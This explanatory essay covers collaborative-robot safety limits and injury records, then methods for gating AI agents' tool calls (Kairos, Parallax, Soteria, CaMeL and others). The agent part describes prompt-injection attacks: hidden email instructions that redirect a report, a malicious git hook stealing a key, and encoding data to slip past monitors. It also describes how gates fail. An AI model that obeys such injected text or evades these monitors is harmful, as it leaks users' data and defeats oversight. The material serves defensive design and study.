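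Sp = 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.26 m

At half the speed and with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds and the required separation distance falls to 0.74 m. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working at distances where a faster one would have to stop.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) examines the trade-off between robot speed and frequent stops in two working factory cells. Each cell had a laser scanner with two nested fields. The robot slowed when someone entered the outer field and stopped when someone entered the inner one. Passers-by trigger fewer stops when the inner field is small, but the arm must then run more slowly or brake harder.

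The researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, then replayed those paths against a set of possible fields to count the stops each field would have caused. As a result, they proposed a safety distance of 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m in one cell. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

This project is a small example of separating planning from action. The camera system only proposed a field, and a safety engineer decided whether to adopt it. Each proposed field came with a speed limit calculated from the separation rule, so a mistake about where people walked would slow production but not reduce safety. The companies would not have allowed the system in a working cell otherwise.

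Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company, and the two they had were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test. They also cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Respondents named ISO/TS 15066 most often. People who feel that a limit reduces their output have a motive to bypass it, as people did when they bridged the switches on fenced machines.

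### How fast an arm may hit someone

Power and force limiting requires converting the force that causes pain into a maximum robot speed. ISO/TS 15066 does this with a simple collision model, in which a robot of mass mR moves at speed v toward a body part of mass mH at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the flesh.

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that instant the force on the body is greatest. By conservation of momentum, the energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair:

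μ = (mR × mH) / (mR + mH)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

F is the largest force the body part may receive. The values come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. Pain starts well before injury, so these limits leave a safety margin. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force.

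Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) calculated the effective mass of the UR10e, a widely sold robot arm, as 10.87 kg, using the specification's rule of half the moving mass plus the load. Their article, named *ISO/TS 15066* after the specification, also gives the specification's values for a hand: a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 280 N for brief contact. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 40 kg, 25 N/mm and a limit of 140 N for sustained contact, which doubles to 280 N for brief contact. These limits still apply, since Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the contact method unchanged.

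For the hand, μ = (10.87 × 0.6) / 11.47 = 0.57 kg. The stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, so:

v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s

For the chest, μ = (10.87 × 40) / 50.87 = 8.55 kg, and:

v = 280 / √(8.55 × 25,000) = 0.61 m/s

The arm is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest because the hand is light and gets pushed out of the way, so little of the robot's energy goes into squeezing it. The formula depends on the hand being free to move.

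### Clamped hands and sharp tools

If the hand is resting on a steel table when the arm comes down, it can't recoil. In the model, this is the same as giving the hand an infinite mass, and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. The permitted speed drops sharply:

| Contact with a 10.87 kg arm | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 8.55 kg | 0.61 m/s |
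| Chest, against a wall | 280 N | 10.87 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, brief contact | 280 N | 10.87 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, sustained contact | 140 N | 10.87 kg | 0.16 m/s |

A wall behind the person makes little difference to the permitted robot speed for contact with the chest, because the trunk is already heavy. For the hand, it cuts the permitted speed by more than three quarters, and by almost 90% if the arm keeps pressing. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate formula for clamping and only changes the force limit. They recommend using the infinite-mass version of the formula wherever the robot could trap someone.

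Even the infinite-mass version can allow speeds that are too high. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms, at speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s calculated from that version, into a device that imitates a trapped hand and records the force. When the contact point was near the middle of the working area, all four arms exceeded the 280 N limit, with forces from 289 to 427 N. Further out, three stayed within it. The team did not test the speeds for a free hand because it expected forces above the 500 N that the device could take.

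One reason for the gap is that the formula treats the robot as a mass coasting into a spring. A real arm's motors may keep pushing until its sensors register the contact, and the arm then needs some distance to brake. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the formula to estimate impact forces on a trapped hand. For a person's back, it mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the robots more than necessary.

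The 2025 standard deals with this by requiring integrators to measure contact forces and pressures in the finished application, as Hartmann and colleagues report. This is the right remedy, but it takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimated more than five hours for three points and two body parts. Integrators must repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes, and factories buy these robots partly because they are easy to move to a new job. A supervisor who is short of time will be tempted to skip the test after fitting a different gripper.

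Sharp tools are a separate problem because injury depends on pressure as well as force, and a small contact area concentrates the force. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the published force limits typically assume an area of no more than one square centimetre. By that rule, a tool edge with a contact area of a tenth of a square centimetre would reduce the speed limit for a free hand from 1.36 to about 0.14 m/s. The specification contains no limits for sharp contact, only an instruction to designers to avoid it.

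The German Aerospace Center mounted sharp tools, including a screwdriver, a knife and a needle, on a KUKA lightweight arm and tested them mostly on lamb tissue and artificial skin. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when the arm's collision detection was off.

A speed limit applies whatever movement the planner requests, but the safe speed depends on the robot's tool and path, which the planner may control. A program, or an AI model in its place, can pick up a sharper tool or choose a path that passes close to a table edge. The robot could then injure someone without exceeding the limit. The integrator has to restrict the tools and paths too, or set the limit for the most dangerous combination of the two.

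Jocelyn and colleagues visited four companies in Quebec, only one of which had its collaborative robot in operation. The integrators called risk assessment the hardest step, and often listed the risks without estimating them. The researchers warn that a company that buys a collaborative robot may still need other safeguards.

Designers can also combine the methods. In a laboratory task, Svarny and colleagues let an arm run at up to 1 m/s until any part of a person came near, then slowed it to a force-limited 0.42 m/s, and stopped it only when the person's head came too close. This performed best of the arrangements they tried. But it relied on an ordinary depth camera and pose-recognition software that had no safety rating, so a factory could not have used it as its safeguard.

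### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

The largest set of robot injury claims so far comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, by Suresh and colleagues (2026). Ohio's state insurance fund covers about two thirds of the state's workers. The researchers searched its claims for words such as "robot", "cobot", "AGV" and "teach pendant" and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read each one and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

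Most of the injuries were minor. In 917 claims (85%), the fund paid only for medical care and the worker missed at most seven days. The other 159 involved eight days or more off work and made up 91% of the $8.3 million in costs. Six workers were permanently unable to work, and their claims accounted for about half of the total cost. One claim was for a death.

Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9% of the claims, and within that group 144 people had been caught or compressed. But many of the injuries had little to do with a moving arm. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading workpieces, caused another 20.6% of the claims, and no fence or force limit would have prevented a back strain from this work. Falls, slips and trips caused 10.6%, and falls cost almost three times as much per claim as the average.

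Yearly claims ranged from 29 to 90 and fell by 51% over the period. Claims with long absences fell by 61%, and medical-only claims by 48%.

The reviewers coded 815 claims (75.7%) as "collaborative," but that coding does not support the conclusion that robots without fences cause three quarters of robot injuries.

| Feature | Coding | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Collaborative | 815 | 75.7% |
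| | Autonomous or automatic | 34 | 3.2% |
| | Undetermined | 227 | 21.1% |
| Cage | Uncaged | 336 | 31.2% |
| | Caged | 150 | 13.9% |
| | Undetermined | 590 | 54.8% |
| Power | Powered | 522 | 48.5% |
| | Unpowered | 202 | 18.8% |
| | Undetermined | 352 | 32.7% |

The reviewers worked from injured workers' descriptions of one to three sentences, which seldom explain how a robot's safety system worked. They coded a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, inspection or welding. Conventional robots behind fences also do all of those jobs, so the claim of a worker who hurt a hand while loading a fenced welding robot could well be coded as collaborative.

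The dates of the claims also rule out force-limited arms as the cause of three quarters of the injuries, since hardly any factory had one for most of that period. The claims begin in 2001, about nine years before industry started to use collaborative robots. IFR's chart of the cobot market begins only in 2017, and *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) found just 14 research articles on industrial cobots up to the end of 2015.

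The caging figures give a firmer bound, because reviewers could establish that the robot was uncaged in only 336 of the 815 claims. Even if all 336 were also collaborative claims, the robot had or may have had a cage in the other 479 (59%). In nearly a fifth of all claims, the robot had no power, so its speed and force settings were irrelevant.

The 75.7% figure is a share of injuries, not a rate. A rate needs a denominator, such as the hours people spent working beside each kind of robot, but the researchers had no reliable employee counts, let alone robot hours. The claims don't show how much of people's time near robots went on tasks the reviewers would call collaborative. If it was 90%, a 75.7% share of injuries would make those tasks safer than the rest, but if it was 30%, they would be much more dangerous.

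### Did safety standards bring the claims down?

Suresh and colleagues suggest that the fall in claims may be evidence that the robot safety standards worked, citing the 2006 and 2011 editions and the 2012 and 2016 guidance for collaborative applications. Their guess is reasonable. If the number of robots in Ohio grew as installations did worldwide, claims per robot fell by more than half, so work around robots probably did get safer.

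A downward trend over 20 years can't show what caused it. If the standards were responsible, claims should have fallen faster after each one came out, and faster in factories with new robots than in those with old ones. The study doesn't test either prediction. The specification for force-limited contact appeared in 2016, so it can't explain any of the decline in the first fifteen years. After that, it could have affected only a small group of new machines, because factories are so unwilling to change a safety design that has passed.

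Several other explanations are possible. Fewer people may have worked near the robots, because each new robot replaced some of them. Most very large employers insure themselves and are missing from the data, so if a company left the state fund, its claims would have dropped out of the data too. The last year in the series is 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for weeks. Workers may also have become less willing to file claims.

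Robots can reduce injuries by taking over dangerous work, even if the robots themselves become no safer. *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%* (Lee, 2023) describes a Bank of Korea analysis of regions between 2010 and 2019. Where the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by 9.95, workplace injuries per 100 workers fell by 8%. The analysis covers injuries of all kinds, so it doesn't directly explain the Ohio figures, but it shows how injuries can fall as robot use grows, for reasons unrelated to a standard.

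The Ohio fund also holds claims that did not involve robots, so researchers could better test the effect of the robot standards by comparing the two groups. Suresh and colleagues found that robot claims in manufacturing fell by 66%. If all other manufacturing claims fell by about as much, the standards explain very little of the decline, but if robot claims fell much further, the case for the standards is stronger. Until someone makes that comparison, the standards are one plausible cause among several.

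### Korea and Europe

Korea's records have more serious cases but the same gap. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* classified 369 accidents by type. In 191 (52%), the robot had jammed, caught or crushed someone, and 134 (36%) were collisions. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, at 31%. About 46% of the accidents happened during operation and 43% during maintenance. Those during operation typically happened when someone removed a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

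Most of those accidents involved a body part with no room to recoil, the kind of contact for which the collision formula works worst. The study does not separate accidents with fenced robots from those with collaborative robots. In two of the three workplaces it describes in detail, however, people loaded and unloaded parts less than two metres from the robot with no barrier. The national total may therefore include many accidents involving robots that had neither fences nor force limits.

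The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports that industrial robots killed or injured 355 people in Korea between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 29 (8%) died, compared with one death among 1,076 claims in Ohio. The difference is mostly due to what each system counts, since the Ohio data include every cut that needed a doctor. The newspaper's figures do not separate the types of robot either.

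The available European figures cover cobot use and working conditions. According to EU-OSHA, 10% of industrial workers who answered a 2024 survey reported cobots in their workplace. Another survey linked cobots with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more working alone. Working alone also affects physical safety, because a person trapped by a robot may need someone else to free them, as the die-cast operator did in 1984.

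These records can't show whether limits on the effector protect people as well as a fence does. To find out, investigators would need to know the robot's model, the safety method in use, whether that method was active at the time, and how many hours people worked beside the robot. Suresh and colleagues ask for injury reports to include the model number, an easy first step that would at least let investigators distinguish a force-limited arm from a conventional one that someone had walked up to.

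For now, the best evidence for force limits comes from physics and measurements in individual robot cells. A slow, light, blunt arm can't deliver much energy to a person who is free to move away, and an integrator can check this with a force gauge. Judging by the injury records, the first places to measure are those where the arm could trap a hand.

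## The gate between an AI model and its tools

A payment tool can have a cap, much as a robot arm has a speed limit. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, sets one up for a tool that issues refunds. The tool, `process_refund`, takes one argument, the amount in whole dollars. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and the tool, checks each call against rules in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. With the long identifiers shortened, the rule is:

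```
permit (principal,
        action == "process_refund",
        resource == "refund-gateway")
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. A call with an amount of 500 matches the rule, so the gateway passes it to the function that issues refunds. The gateway refuses a call for 2000 because it doesn't match, and Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. The tutorial sends both test calls from a command line, with no model involved. The decision depends only on the request, so nothing a customer writes to the agent can raise the limit.

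Under this rule, an agent could still issue ten refunds of $900. A refund of minus $500 also satisfies "less than 1000", and the outcome would then depend on the refund function. The rule also can't check whether the customer bought anything. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, a rule's only context is the tool's declared inputs, and this tool declares only one.

### From a proposed call to a refund

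Before comparing any number with a limit, a fuller gate *parses* the model's output into fields that a program can check. A refund call with the amount "about five hundred" fails at this stage because the tool requires a whole number. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that also discards the model's explanation at this stage, so persuasive wording in a proposal has no effect on the decision.

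The gate then puts the call into a standard form. In one of Fatmi's examples, an agent wants to put a payments service into use. It might phrase the request as an English sentence, as a call to a tool named "deploy" with the environment "prod", or as a "release" to "production". All three become the same record, with the operation *deploy*, the resource *payments* and the environment *production*. Without this step, a rule about "production" could miss a call that used "prod". Somebody has to supply the list of synonyms, though, and the rule can still miss any name that isn't on it.

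Faramesh hashes the standard form of each action to produce a short fingerprint, which changes if any part of the action changes. It executes only one action per fingerprint. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, none caused a second execution. This would keep a company from paying a refund twice when an agent retries after a slow reply. However, two genuine refunds of $50 would also share a fingerprint unless the record included a distinguishing detail, such as an order number.

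Next comes the policy check. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, divide it among parties outside the model. An administrator lists the tools the agent may use, the author of each tool rates its impact, and whoever starts the task sets a ceiling on impact. An outside service can also refuse access to a particular resource. A call goes ahead only if the tool is on the list, the service agrees, and

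impact ≤ min(task ceiling, tool cap)

Reading has an impact rating of 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. If the developer of a refund tool rated it 1, a routine scheduled job with an impact ceiling of 0 could look up orders but not issue refunds. The planner doesn't set the ceiling, so it can't raise it.

A component other than the planner should hold the password needed to carry out a permitted payment. Fatmi's gate issues a signed permit for one exact fingerprint, and the *executor*, the program that runs the tool, rejects any call without one. In Fatmi's tests, 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly all failed, as did 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action. The design works only if every executor checks permits, and it doesn't establish that the user wanted the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in the credentials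 that cloud companies attach to tools. These credentials identify the agent and its permissions, but not the task that justifies a call. A refund requested by a customer would use the same credential as one triggered by a hidden instruction.

If the action runs code, the gate should run that code in a sandbox. A badly configured sandbox produces no warning, so Parallax, the system that Fokou describes, tests its sandbox every time it starts. The agent's process tries to read and write files on the host and to open a forbidden network connection. If any attempt succeeds, Parallax does not start.

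The gate also records its decision. In Faramesh, each record contains the action's fingerprint, the version of the policy, the decision and a hash of the previous record, so altering an old record breaks the chain after it. An investigator can rerun an old decision under a new policy. Standardising, checking and recording an action took a median of 2.2 milliseconds on a desktop-class computer, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to produce the call.

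The last part is a way to undo the action. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) sorts calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible, and requires extra authorisation for irreversible ones. Parallax saves a copy of a file before deleting or overwriting it, and by default keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. A refund is compensable at best, since the company can ask for the money back but can't undo the payment itself. Sending an email is irreversible, and Fokou recommends human approval for actions like that.

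### Where the gate stands

The refund gate works at the tool layer, where each action has a name and labelled arguments. This makes rules easy to write, but the gate covers only actions that arrive as tool calls. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, Parallax checks the command that starts the script but, as Fokou acknowledges, not the script's contents. The script could delete a hundred files after the gate had approved one harmless-looking command.

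A gate at the boundary of the operating system covers those deletions, because every program has to go through the operating system to change a file or use the network. But the gate has less information about the purpose of each deletion. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of two file writes that are identical at this level, although one comes from sound reasoning and the other from a false memory that an attacker planted.

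Ordinary software has the same problem but more layers in which to address it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an operating system can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Each check is made by the layer that has the relevant information. An agent turns a broad request into low-level actions with few layers in between where a designer could put a check.

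One remedy is to combine the two positions. AgentKernel first checks a call against the agent's identity and the origin of the inputs, then turns the result into a list of permitted operations. The operating system enforces that list on the tool and everything the tool starts. *ActPlane* (2026) lets the agent declare policies, such as running the tests before saving a change, and enforces them in the core of the operating system, which adds 1.9% to 8.4% to running time. This helps when an agent forgets a step, but it's a weaker defence against a hijacked planner, which has no reason to declare a rule that would stop it.

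*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, also describes gates that check a call against earlier calls. AWS offers such rules too, including an example that permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. A similar rule could require an order lookup before a refund, which the simple cap can't do.

### Holding an effect until there is more evidence

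Some actions are hard to judge when the agent proposes them, no matter where the gate is placed. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following a guide on the web. One step in the guide is to install a *hook*, a script that git runs before saving each new version. Many legitimate guides include this step, but a malicious one could plant a hook that steals the user's private key. The difference appears only when the hook runs, so a gate that must allow or refuse the installation immediately will either block legitimate work or let the malicious hook in.

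Kairos can also defer the decision. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine. Its file changes go into a temporary layer that looks real from inside, while the user's folder stays as it was. Network requests pass through a proxy outside the machine. For each effect, the policy applies three checks:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, come from a trusted source?
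3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the effect passes all three, Kairos releases it. If only the second or third fails, Kairos defers it and lets the agent continue. In the example, the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the key, and the policy refuses that request. A separate decision-maker then has good evidence for discarding the hook. Hempel and colleagues used a language model as the decision-maker, though a person could do the job. The decision-maker can release deferred effects but cannot override the policy's refusals.

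How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next. Kairos keeps file changes in the temporary layer. If a request would only return a confirmation, as a refund might, Kairos holds it at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the contents of a web page, the request has to be approved before it goes out. Kairos also holds later effects that build on a held one, and releases or discards them together. It can restore the files but not the model's context, which may still contain a confirmation of something that never happened, so it sends the agent a list of the effects it withheld.

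Hempel and colleagues tested this with an agent using GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which the agent reads content containing an attacker's instruction.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing instead of deferring | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

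In this test, all of the protection came from the policy. Deferral made the policy practical, since half of the ordinary tasks failed under the strict version. In the runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the decision-maker wrongly refused only one of the rest.

Kairos adds modest computing overhead: about 2 milliseconds per file operation, 1.2 milliseconds per network request, and 17.7% more tokens (33.6% under attack). Lost work can be a bigger drawback. On a second benchmark, where agents have to work out the steps as they go, agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Each stand-in reply is a guess at the real one, and later steps may depend on it.

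The benchmarks behind these figures simulate their tools inside a program, so the researchers fed Kairos named tool calls instead of the file operations and requests it would receive in use, and did not test the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that rules at the real boundary can express less, which would leave more for the decision-maker to judge. On a third benchmark, an attacker program that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that succeeded against Kairos came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision-maker treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

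Kairos guarantees that no effect leaves the machine until the gate releases it, however the planner behaves. It is harder to ensure that the gate releases only the right effects. Kairos traces a value by matching its text, so a planner could defeat the match by encoding a stolen key before sending it. This is one of several limits on what any monitor can enforce.

### Parallax under attack

Fokou's Parallax combines most of these parts and is the fullest statement of the idea. The planner runs in its own process, with no access to files or a command line. It can connect only to the model provider and to a second process, called the engine, which contains the tools and the gate.

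A proposed action goes through up to four tiers of review. Written rules decide the cases they can from the type of action and the file path. Text patterns and a small classifier examine most of the rest. A separate language model judges the cases they can't settle. It receives the action but not the conversation, so an attacker can't influence it through earlier messages. A person reviews the few cases that remain. If any tier crashes or times out, the gate refuses the action.

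Parallax also attaches sensitivity labels to data, to catch harm that is spread over several steps. For example, reading a password file and opening a web address can each be harmless. If the file is labelled "restricted", the gate refuses to send its contents to an outside address, however many steps come between. The labels depend on file paths and recognisable patterns, so a password in an ordinary notes file may not be labelled. The label also has to stay attached to the data as the data passes through the model, and Hempel and colleagues regard tracking individual values through a model as an unsolved problem.

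Fokou treats the planner as compromised, so the test replaced it with a program that sent harmful tool calls straight to the gate. Fokou had first tried the attacks on three language models, but they refused all of them, so those runs did not test the gate. The 280 cases covered direct and hidden instructions, harm spread over several steps, disguised commands, attacks through other agents, and attacks on the gate itself.

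At the default setting, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. The three it let through were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists a computer's settings. Each was ambiguous, and the language model in the third tier had to assess it without information about the task. Hiding the conversation from this model protects it from manipulation but also removes the evidence it would need to assess such actions.

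The strictest setting blocked all 280, but it also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%). The classifier caused 14 of those refusals by mistaking ordinary file contents and emails for attacks, mostly because it was trained on text containing injected instructions rather than on agents' actions. If each action had an independent 36% chance of refusal, a five-action task would finish without a refusal about one time in nine. In practice, the refusals would fall mainly on agents that write files, send email or make web requests. Fokou expects users to disable a gate that interferes with their work, as factory workers do with awkward interlocks.

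By Fokou's count, the rules stopped 43 of the 280 attacks, fewer than the design might suggest. The patterns and classifier stopped 163, the language model 73 and a person one. The separation ensures that every proposal reaches the gate, but in most of these cases the outcome depended on pattern matching or a model's judgement.

A fixed set of test cases is useful for finding gaps. Fokou's early tests showed that the rules didn't cover certain password files and system folders, so Fokou added rules for them, along with 17 new text patterns. The published figures describe the gate after those fixes. They show that it handles the attacks Fokou had thought of, but they overstate how well it would handle new ones.

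Even with fresh cases, the samples would be small. If the 50 legitimate actions were a random sample, zero refusals would still be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. The same calculation for 280 blocked attacks gives a miss rate of up to about 1%. But attackers don't choose calls at random. One who finds a call that gets through can use it repeatedly, so a 1% miss rate in a test could become much higher in use.

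### Rules that a program can prove

Fokou's gate hands hard cases to a language model. In Nguyen's *VerAct*, the model only proposes actions, and a program verifies them against explicit logical rules. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a constraint. When models checked their own actions, performance fell by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and bad arithmetic (33.5%). An ordinary program avoids both problems, which matter when checking medication limits or spending thresholds.

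He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use logic for rules that connect several calls. One of them covers refunds by an airline's agent. In slightly simplified notation:

∀ refund *r*, ∃ lookup *l*: *l*.reservation = *r*.reservation and *l*.result ⇝ *r*.amount

Every refund requires a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount must come from that lookup's result. The wavy arrow means "supplies the value of". A planner that invents the amount, or copies it from a stranger's email, breaks the rule even if the amount is under $1,000.

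Soteria checks a plan against the rules before the agent starts, then checks each tool call against the record of what the agent has done so far. The advance check can't cover everything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no way to represent plans that allows both open-ended planning and complete checking in advance.

In tests by He and colleagues on 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations with any model. The check on individual calls was essential to this result. With only the checked plan, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 12 times on the airline tasks, partly because agents don't always follow their plans. It broke none once the gate was added. The design also nearly guarantees zero violations, because the gate blocks any call that would break a rule and the scoring counts breaches of the same rules.

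The agents also remained useful. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative, counting only tasks completed without violations. When the gate refuses a call, Soteria's checked plan gives the agent another way to proceed. Each task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 with no gate. On a harder set of file and document tasks, the same model completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without a gate, it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

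Guerin and Guerin's KAIJU tells a planner only that a step failed, because an attacker who learns the reason for a refusal can adjust the next attempt. Soteria gives the planner the reason and the remaining options. A planner that hasn't been hijacked needs that help, but a hijacked one could exploit it, so the better choice depends on which a designer expects to encounter more often.

### Who writes the rules

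People still have to turn a company's policy into rules, though models increasingly draft them. AWS can generate the refund rule from the sentence "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, and preconditions, which block a call until a condition is met. It lists each rule beside its source sentence so a reviewer can compare the two.

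Drafts need that review because a model can leave out conditions. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model omitted ownership conditions 60% of the time and status conditions 44% of the time. In a refund rule, the ownership condition might be that the order belongs to the customer, and the status condition that it has arrived. Without the ownership condition, the rule would run without errors and permit refunds on other people's orders. Automatic checks against the original text reduced both omission rates to zero on the test data.

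People make such mistakes too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake would only inconvenience a customer, but the same kind of mistake in a prohibition could let through a payment that should be blocked.

The effect of a missing rule depends on the gate's default. Cedar denies any call that matches no rule, so a forgotten permission blocks legitimate work and people soon report it. A forgotten prohibition is harder to notice because a broad permission may already cover the harmful call. Kairos defers effects it can't confirm are acceptable under its policy, and Parallax sends unmatched actions to the next tier. Soteria blocks only calls that would break a stated rule, so a call goes through if the rule against it is missing.

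*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that having rules a computer can execute does not prove the policy is complete, and recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by other people. The researchers spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark. A model drafted them, and the researchers went through each policy clause by clause, ending up with 24 to 41 formulas. Their audit still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing.

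## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

If a planner has just read a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced the calls it proposes, and many of those calls will resemble ordinary work when the gate checks them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. The gate can't block all outgoing email, because the user asked the agent to send one.

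The system could refuse every consequential call once the planner has read anything an outsider might have written, but an email assistant could then do little after reading email. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested similar rules on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hempel and colleagues used for Kairos. With GPT-4o as the planner, the rules reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, averaged over the benchmark's four groups, from 84% to 42%.

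A second split, between two models, avoids some of this loss. One plans the steps from the user's request alone, and the other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads emails and web pages, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any time. Ordinary software, called the *controller*, passes material between them.

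Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores the text as `$VAR1` without showing it to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display `$VAR2` to the user, without having read either the email or the summary.

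Willison made one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the whole design. The pattern also doesn't protect the data that a plan uses. If a plan needs an address from an email, the model that extracts it has read the attacker's text and may return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL to address it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

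### One run of CaMeL

In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Take the request "Send the report to the address in this email". A plan modelled on Willison's example might be:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the address for the report in [email]",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
report = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address,
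           subject="Report",
           attachment=report)
```

The planner writes all of this before anything opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and serves as the gate.

1. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches a tag to it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a tag records where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file.
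2. The quarantined model searches the email for the address. Suppose the attacker has added a line saying that the address has changed. The model returns the attacker's address, which passes the format check because it is a well-formed email address.
3. The interpreter stores the address. Because the address came from the email, it gets the email's untrusted tag.
4. The interpreter fetches the report and tags it with the people who may read it.
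5. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The policy in Willison's account lets the email go if the recipient is a known, trusted address. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

The hidden line changed one value but could not add a step, such as forwarding the rest of the mailbox. However, the real address would also have been tagged as untrusted, because it would have come from the same email. Unless the user already knows the recipient, the system has to prompt the user about the right address as well as the wrong one, and the user has to notice the difference.

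### What the planner fixes

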